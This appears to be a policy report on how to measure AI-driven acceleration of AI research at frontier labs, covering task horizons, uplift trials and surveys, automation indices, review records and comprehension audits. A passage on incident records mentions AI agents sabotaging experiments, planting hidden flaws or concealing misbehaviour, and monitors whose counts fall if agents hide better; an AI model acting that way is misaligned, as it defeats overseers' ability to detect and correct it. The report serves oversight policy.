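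Naam argues that such figures show how badly benchmarks mislead. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI, even after a generous adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google, he estimates about nine minutes. His estimates on METR's scale, derived from the models' scores on a capability index, are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the 40-hour trigger applied to real tasks at OpenAI, it would be 7.2 doublings away in October 2026. At four months per doubling, it would fire in March 2029 instead of August 2027.

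Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check, which treats the two groups of tasks as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fits a logistic curve to each month's success rates. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. Each curve is fitted to just two points, and the 80% values lie far outside their range. The calculation still supports Naam on reliability, but it also shows rapid progress on long tasks that his 80% standard does not capture.

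### Why the results disagree

Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who don't know the code or the project. METR compares them to new hires and says its times probably overestimate what an expert would need. Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. A factor of ten would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold.

The tasks themselves probably explain much of the rest. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, and reinforcement learning works best under those same conditions. Real assignments may be vague, depend on earlier conversations or have no agreed standard of success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

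OpenAI's figures have their own weakness, because the company's staff choose which tasks to give to agents. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as models improved. The success rate will understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents get better, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

Neither kind of figure can replace the other. OpenAI's is more relevant to a research-automation trigger, but the company selects the tasks and estimates the results. METR's is more independent and easier to repeat, but less informative about research.

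### What a capability test can do in law

The main legal advantage of a capability test is that an outsider can run it before a company starts using a model. The evaluator doesn't need records of the staff's work. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which is short enough for a regulator to require one before internal deployment.

A horizon is better evidence that a model is far below a threshold than that it has crossed one. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement with respect to automating AI research. Even the top of that range is under six hours, so the uncertainty would hardly matter to a rule with a 40-hour threshold. A statute could exempt models whose horizons are clearly below the threshold and require a fuller assessment of the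 rest. The most capable models would all need the fuller assessment, but smaller developers could avoid the expense.

Such a statute would have to make testing compulsory and protect the evaluator's independence. METR chooses which models to test, and by August 2026 it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review did not change its conclusions but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

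Even a perfect test would not show how a company uses its model. One developer might have thousands of agents run experiments around the clock while another uses the same model to answer staff questions, and the model's score would be the same in both cases. A developer could also automate much of its research using a model with a short task horizon by splitting the work into small pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however much work they add up to.

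METR needed confidential evidence from inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A high score on a capability test is a good reason to require that kind of inspection, but on its own it only weakly supports making a developer give up a fifth of its computing power.

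## Measuring how much faster researchers work with AI

Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it, so an uplift of 2 means twice as much. Test scores can't show how much uplift a company gets from its models, but evidence from the people who work with them might. A company can measure uplift in three main ways: run a randomised trial in which staff do some work with AI and some without, ask staff to estimate their own gain, or compare records of their output from before and after they started using AI.

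Each method has to estimate what people would have done without AI. That gets harder every year, because fewer people still work that way.

### Randomised trials

The best-known trial used AI tools from the first half of 2025. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

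Those tools are long out of date, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI. The more lasting finding is that skilled people were wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

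Some developers refused to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, the kind of task that would have shown a large uplift. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant.

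In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and nine hours on each of the other four. Using AI on all ten cuts the total from 100 hours to 58, a saving of 42%. If the developer submits only the six tasks where AI saves one hour, the saving measured in the trial is 10%.

Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them.

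A company could avoid part of the selection problem by drawing tasks from its own queue and requiring staff to take part, but it would lose working time. The loss would be greatest when uplift is highest, which is when a regulator would most want the result. Suppose 60 researchers each contribute 15 tasks a quarter, each task takes four hours with AI, and half of the 900 tasks are done without it. At an uplift of 2, those 450 tasks take an extra 1,800 hours, about one person's working year. At an uplift of 12, they take an extra 19,800 hours, or about 330 of each researcher's roughly 500 working hours that quarter.

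METR is considering cheaper or more reliable designs, including short, intensive experiments at higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but that requires a very large workforce. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three such experiments, which companies ran on 4,867 developers in total. Developers with an AI code-suggestion tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 500 researchers and equally noisy data, the standard error would be about 32 points. A company that measured a doubling could then conclude that there was some gain, but it couldn't rule out that the true gain was only 50%.

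A company could also compare its newest model with the previous one, so that nobody has to give up AI. That would be much cheaper, but it measures only the latest improvement. Multiplying several such results to estimate the total uplift would compound their errors.

### Asking the staff

Surveys take little staff time. A half-hour questionnaire given to 500 researchers each quarter takes 250 hours a quarter, and an informal poll takes almost none. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, rank staff surveys among the most straightforward measures for a company and say that randomised comparisons need significantly more effort.

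Self-reported uplift at Anthropic has risen quickly. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median estimate of 2 in November 2025, and the median in the company's March 2026 survey was 4. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff using the most capable internal model reported an average uplift of about 12. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

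METR saw the October polls during its investigation of Anthropic and considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR objected that staff had put little effort into their answers, and that a gain for one person is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. In May, METR had made related criticisms of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

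A figure of 12 would still indicate a large speedup if it were inflated as much as the estimates in METR's first trial. The developers in that trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8. But nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and people who last worked without AI a year ago may have little idea how long their current tasks would take without it.

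The type of average matters too. If nine people answer 3 and one answers 93, the mean is 12 and the median is 3. A rule that referred only to "average uplift" would let the company choose either figure.

The wording of the question may matter even more. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May, it asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable. The two can differ widely, because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. Thomas Kwa of METR says that people there may redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. AI might save 20 hours on such a job, but nobody would have spent 20 hours on it without AI. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the median self-reported gain in value among the 349 respondents was a factor of between 1.4 and 2, and adds that there are reasons to doubt even that.

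### Counting what people produce

Output records avoid relying on researchers' estimates of their own speed, and companies already have most of them. Once the software to combine code histories with logs of AI use is built, an analyst could probably produce each quarter's figures in a few weeks. The hard part is finding a unit of output that remains comparable after researchers start using AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 a month on average, 2.09 times the early 2025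 average of 21.2.

Part of that rise might have happened anyway. Some developers adopted AI earlier than others and some never did, so the researchers could compare changes in output among colleagues in the same month. This comparison gave their main estimate of 1.46. They don't claim to know the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The extra pull requests seem to represent real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their changes into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers say that their checks do not show how valuable the added code was.

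The company also reviewed its code less thoroughly. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure would not reveal every defect. Legislators worried about oversight may find the decline in human review a more useful warning than the rise in output.

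Output also grows much less when the unit is closer to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the output of AI tool users with that of similar developers over time. Successive generations of tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by a cumulative 40%, then 140%, then 180%. The 180% gain shrank to 50% for projects and 30% for releases. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps and no rise in total usage.

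They attribute this to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get it ready for users. AI research has different bottlenecks. An experiment needs computing time and a good idea, but no customers. The nearest equivalent of a release is an improvement that makes it into a finished model. Counting those improvements would be more meaningful, but a company may produce only a few models a year, so the count would be too small and irregular for a quarterly rule.

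Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to the website Mentat, Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Amdahl's law limits how much an uplift of 12 on some tasks can speed up research as a whole. Suppose half a researcher's time goes to tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast, and AI doesn't help with the other half. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/12, or 54.2 hours, so the researcher is 1.85 times as fast overall.

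Progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments. If researchers' work and compute have equal weight, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making every researcher 1.85 times as fast without adding compute then multiplies the rate of progress by the square root of 1.85, or about 1.36.

The example assumes that the quality of the work stays the same, that AI helps all researchers equally and that ideas don't get harder to find. It also assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in the same proportions as before, and this assumption makes a large difference. If researchers can write code 12 times faster, they may run many more experiments that need a lot of code and little thought.

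Kwa (2026) gives a formula that allows for this: U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)), where U is the researcher's uplift, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ is how easily extra code can substitute for other work. In the table, β is one half and g is 12.

| Value of σ | Basis for the value | Researcher uplift | Rate of progress with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
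| 0 | Fixed proportions, as in the example | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 | Demirer and colleagues' estimate for AI and human effort in software | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | Kwa's lower bound for Anthropic | 2.41 | 1.55 |
| 1 | A common default in economics | 3.46 | 1.86 |

None of these cases doubles the rate of progress. If labour and compute have equal weights, a doubling requires a researcher uplift of 4. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which would lower the required uplift to about 3.5.

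Kwa prefers to start from how much code people produce, because it reflects how they have changed their use of time. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and useful code has grown eightfold along with total code, his model implies an uplift of about 2.8. With Greenblatt's weights, research and development would be about 1.77 times as fast. The uplift barely changes for σ between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work, only an enormous coding speed-up could have led people to write eight times as much, and that speed-up would also have freed much of their time. A smaller speed-up explains the same output if code is a good substitute, because people have then moved their time into coding.

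However, AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that it writes 1.83 times as many. Correcting for this, and for AI's smaller benefit on important code, reduces the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. His best guess is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

His model also shows how a threshold based on uplift could be triggered too late. If Anthropic's compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift rose to 3.5, AI's contribution alone would double the pace of progress, but the overall pace would by then be about five times as fast.

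### What the law could use an uplift figure for

An uplift figure is too uncertain to be the sole trigger for a burdensome legal obligation. If the company in He and colleagues' study had faced a rule that applied at an uplift of 2, the raw count of 2.09 would have triggered it, but the researchers' main estimate of 1.46 would not. Both figures are defensible and come from the same records, so a dispute over which to use could easily last beyond the quarter.

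Surveys and trials are more useful together because they tend to err in opposite directions. Staff usually overestimate their own uplift, while trials miss the people and tasks that benefit most. A low result from an honest survey is therefore fairly good evidence that uplift is low, and a high result from a trial is strong evidence that it is high. A statute could, for example, excuse a company from further checks if its staff's median estimate is below 1.5. If a trial found an uplift above 3.5, the law could presume that AI had greatly accelerated the company's research unless the company proved otherwise. Results in between would lead to an outside inspection. An outside party would have to run the survey and keep the answers anonymous, because staff have a reason to answer low if they know a high answer will bring new duties.

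The law would also have to specify the survey question, the staff who answer it and the type of average. "How much more valuable is your work?" is a better question than "How much faster are you?" because it discourages people from counting work that was hardly worth doing.

Companies should start collecting baselines soon. A regulator could have researchers timed on a fixed set of research tasks without AI, then have staff timed on comparable tasks with each new generation of models. Most of the cost would come at the start, but the tasks would gradually become less like researchers' actual work.

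Even a good uplift measure works only while people do the research with AI's help. According to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic staff told METR that assisting researchers is still the main way AI speeds up their work, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI will miss any projects that agents start and finish on their own.

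## Measuring how much of a company's research AI already does

A company's records can capture projects that AI agents run by themselves, because agents use computing power and leave logs even when no researcher takes part. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, many of which a company could compile from its accounts, logs and permission settings. They warn that many of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, and that the records might barely change when AI takes over the last task holding progress back.

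### The share of code written by AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published the share of their code that AI writes. Google's figure was 50% of new code at the start of 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that it later rose to 75%, and cites 80% for OpenAI and more than 80% of merged code for Anthropic. A headline in The Decoder puts Anthropic above 90%.

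All three companies would have met a legal threshold of 75%, even though Google, unlike Anthropic, says it has not reached its own research thresholds. The measure also cannot rise much further.

AI's share of a company's code rises easily because people use AI to write code they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Authorship is also hard to assign, since people and AI often edit the same file. And because code is only one part of research, AI could write all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment and interpreted every result.

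### Spending and computing power

Capital share is the simplest of Chan and colleagues' metrics to calculate:

capital share = (computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100

Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If AI lets it cut the $2 billion to $1 billion, the share rises to 89% (8 ÷ 9). But the share also rises to 89% (16 ÷ 18) if the company keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model. If cheaper chips instead halve its computing bill, the share falls to 67% (4 ÷ 6), although AI does as much of the work as before.

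A breakdown of computing power by use would help tell these cases apart. The company would report how much goes to training, experiments, evaluation, its own use of finished models, and serving customers. If its own use grows much faster than its customers' use, AI is probably doing more of the research. More efficient models can hide this trend by doing the same work with less computing power. Companies already track computing power closely to control costs, so most of the extra effort would go into classifying it by use.

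Anthropic has published part of such a breakdown. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and about 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. A rule would need to require figures for the whole quarter, because a company that reports a single week can choose a flattering one.

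### Time, review and incidents

Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what researchers do on their computers. If people spend less time writing code and analysing results, and more time instructing agents and checking their output, they have handed some of their work to AI. But once agents need less supervision, researchers spend less time on them, and the company may look less automated than before. Staff may also object to the monitoring, and the software misses any thinking people do away from their desks.

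Records of human review reveal more about oversight. A company would take a random sample of AI-written code, analyses and training logs, and record whether a person reviewed each item and how thoroughly. It would also record any defects found, how serious they were and when they were found. A fall in the share of items reviewed is a direct sign of weaker oversight. If defects become more common at the same level of review, AI's work needs closer checking.

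The recorded defect rate is misleading if the amount of review changes. Suppose AI makes 1,000 code changes a quarter, 100 of them are faulty, and reviewers who check everything catch 80. The recorded rate is 8%. If reviewers check only half the changes in the next quarter, they catch about 40 and the rate falls to 4%, although the code is just as bad. A company can avoid this by thoroughly checking a fixed number of randomly chosen changes every quarter.

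Incident records cover attempts by AI systems to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, planting a hidden flaw in code or concealing misbehaviour. Each entry would describe the circumstances and severity of the attempt, how the company detected it, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

Anthropic's figures show how much an incident count depends on the monitoring. In August 2026, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Many of the blocked actions may have been innocent mistakes. The count would rise if the monitor became stricter, even if the agents behaved the same way,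 and it would fall if the agents got better at hiding what they did. Incident counts are therefore better suited to triggering an investigation than to imposing duties automatically.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

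- At AL0, AI has no part in the task. At the levels just above, it assists.
- At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of the task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it without any human involvement.

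*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how the company carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

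By this measure, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly.

These results imply that at least 64% of the work was at "collaborates", one level below "leads". A modest improvement in the models, or a decision to supervise them less closely, could move much of that work up a level and raise the headline figure from 26% towards 90%. The earlier rise may have happened in a similar way, with many tasks already close to the threshold for "leads" before they reached it. A regulator would learn more from the share of work at every level than from the 26% alone.

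The choice of weights can also change the result. Suppose a company has ten tasks that would each take a person ten hours. AI leads three of them, and a person spends one hour supervising each. AI leads 4% of the work (3 ÷ 73) if tasks are weighted by the hours staff now spend on them, but 30% if they are weighted by the hours they would take without AI. Current staff hours are easier to record, but they give AI-led tasks less weight as people withdraw from them. Weighting by hours without AI requires an estimate of how long people would have taken, which is also what makes uplift hard to measure.

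A law would also have to specify when the list of tasks changes. A fixed list makes quarters comparable but gradually stops resembling the company's work. A fresh sample each quarter stays relevant, but the index might then rise because the company's work changed rather than because AI did more of it. Calculating the index both ways for a few quarters would show how much the results differ. Neither method would include work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers abandon an idea.

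The most obvious weakness is that Claude rates Claude's work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A new version of the rater might assign the same work a different level. Anthropic could test for this by having the new version re-rate earlier tasks.

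It could also have people rate a random sample of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and a true share near 26%, the sampling error would be about 3 percentage points either way. At fifteen minutes a task, the ratings would take 250 hours, which is little time for a figure that might determine a company's legal duties.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this goal by what the system can do rather than by the percentage of research it does. People must be able to direct the system through clearly specified research work, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

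Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction. But those tasks are much shorter than the few days the definition specifies, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

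OpenAI's intervention rate can't be compared with Anthropic's index. If a person corrects the agent once during a task, OpenAI counts the task as an intervention, but it could still be work that AI "leads" on Epoch's scale. A regulator with only these two figures couldn't tell which company had automated more of its research.

OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The ratio first exceeded one in June. Running time is a poor measure of work done, because agents that finished the same tasks in half the time would halve the ratio.

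OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. It measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Planning may need far fewer tokens than code, so agents could influence important decisions without raising this figure much. Chan and colleagues' proposal for high-stakes decisions would be more informative. Whenever staff approve a large training run, an allocation of computing power or a release, they would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so a regulator would also want to see the documents behind a few decisions.

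### Testing whether staff understand the work

A person can approve work without understanding it, and none of these records would show whether they understood it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of an unfamiliar programming library.

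One proposal is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral exam for a doctorate. An independent auditor with expert knowledge chooses a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it before telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, which might last ninety minutes. Team members must explain how the work was designed, what the code does, how it can fail and how they reached their conclusions. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

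The team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on every important aspect, so in effect it can delegate to AI only as much as it can still explain. Members don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. If the gaps are less serious, the team passes conditionally and gets a deadline for filling them. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release systems, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

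This gives legislators a natural point at which to act, which automation metrics lack. A rule against releasing a system that no one responsible for it understands is easy to justify, unlike a rule that accepts 40% automation but not 41%.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

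One failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 29%. The audits would therefore work better as a condition for continuing particular projects than as a company-wide threshold.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the idea has not been tried in practice. They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and arrange their access. The pilot would test, among other things, whether two auditors who grade the same team separately agree at least 90% of the time. If they didn't, a company could reasonably challenge any failing result that stopped a release.

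The paper includes evidence that human review is under strain. It analyses code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

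Reviewers seem to have spread a similar amount of attention over much more code. Contributors submitted about 2.8 times as much code as before and received a little under half as many comments per line, so each still received at least as many comments in total. This is only a rough estimate because it combines a median with a pooled average.

The share of changes that people reviewed at all is less alarming. It stayed near 80% for changes without detectable AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with AI, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Review was least common for 42 accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter through automated tools. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those changes, down from about 50% in early 2024, although the decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

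Open-source projects differ from AI companies, and AI use is hard to detect from outside. The researchers found traces of it in only 17% of changes by the end of the study period, and they treat that figure as a minimum. Comments are also an imperfect sign of understanding, since a reviewer may study a change closely and have nothing to say. The results justify trying comprehension audits at AI companies, but they don't show that those companies' researchers have lost track of their work.

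### Records every developer could keep

A regulator could start with the eight records below. They leave out the share of code written by AI, which has little room left to rise, and time tracking, which intrudes on staff and can produce lower figures as automation rises.

| Record | What the developer reports each quarter | Rule for keeping it comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Research costs for computing, staff and everything else | Give amounts and chip prices as well as percentages |
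| Computing power | Amounts for training, experiments, internal agents, safety work and customers | Cover the whole quarter |
| Automation | Share of tasks at each level from AL0 to AL5 | Use common categories and weights, and have people rate a random sample |
| Intervention | Share of successful agent tasks in which a person stepped in, by task length | Use one definition of an intervention |
| Review | Share of AI output that people reviewed, and the defects in it | Check a fixed number of random items thoroughly |
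| Decisions | AI's role in major decisions, and the actions agents may take without approval | Record decisions at sign-off, and list exceptions to the permissions |
| Incidents | Attempts to subvert research, by severity, and the total number of agent actions | Note every change in the monitoring |
| Understanding | Results of comprehension audits | Report random audits separately from targeted ones |

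Developers should keep the underlying data as well as the totals, so that a regulator can recalculate old figures when a definition changes. Someone outside the company would also need to check the figures.

Chan and colleagues consider computing records and major decisions highly sensitive, and suggest that governments could collect some metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets, but a regulator could not tell from them which developer had crossed a threshold. For that, it would need each company's full figures, including the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment.

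## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

A company could automate most of its research without improving its models any faster, so records of whether people or AI did the work can't show whether a trigger based on the speed of progress has been met. A regulator also needs to know how fast the models are improving, how that compares with an earlier period, and how much of the difference is due to AI. METR tried to answer these questions at Anthropic in 2026, using data that outsiders don't normally see.

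### From benchmark scores to a slope

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. A capability index combines many benchmarks of differing difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. It assumes that they determine the model's score as follows:

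score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Software then finds the values that best fit all the available scores. Two models can be compared even if they were given different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A model at 170 should score 95% and 73%, and a model at 180 should score 98% and 88%. Raising capability from 170 to 180 adds only 3 percentage points to the score on the easier benchmark, so a few faulty questions could hide the improvement. This matters at Anthropic because, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the benchmarks there are increasingly saturated.

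To measure acceleration, an analyst plots the scores of the company's best models by date, fits one line up to a chosen break date and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. A line through eight of its best models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. From that baseline, a slope ratio of 1.9 would mean a gain of about 26 points a year.

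The ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point, but using it means assuming that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. That assumption comes from the choice of formula, and a different formula could stretch one part of the scale and change the ratio.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the published case relies heavily on the AECI.

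METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR also considered the unpublished evidence and concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which makes sense because it has to allow for doubts about the index as well as scatter in the scores.

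METR would not have expected this result. Its report, translated into German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for this. Most METR staff on the project came to believe progress had roughly doubled, but the team still disagreed about parts of the evidence.

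METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration, though training compute was still growing and improving the models. This finding doesn't cover the compute that runs AI agents, which is the kind Ball emphasises.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the judgement, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the full report.

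METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. The finding matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires a trend that seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

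In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

### How much of the speed-up AI accounts for

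A slope ratio of 1.9 means that progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old rate. If AI is responsible for 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.72, and AI-attributable acceleration is 1.72 times the old rate. The table shows how this result changes with the slope ratio and AI's share of the increase.

| Total acceleration | AI causes 50% of the extra | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
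| 1.5 (lower end of METR's interval) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

With an 80% share, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone had doubled the old rate.

A legislator might instead ask how much slower the company's progress would be today without AI. It would run at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes progress 1.61 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The more other causes have contributed, the more this result differs from a measure of how far AI has raised progress above its past rate. Anthropic's policy mentions both kinds of baseline.

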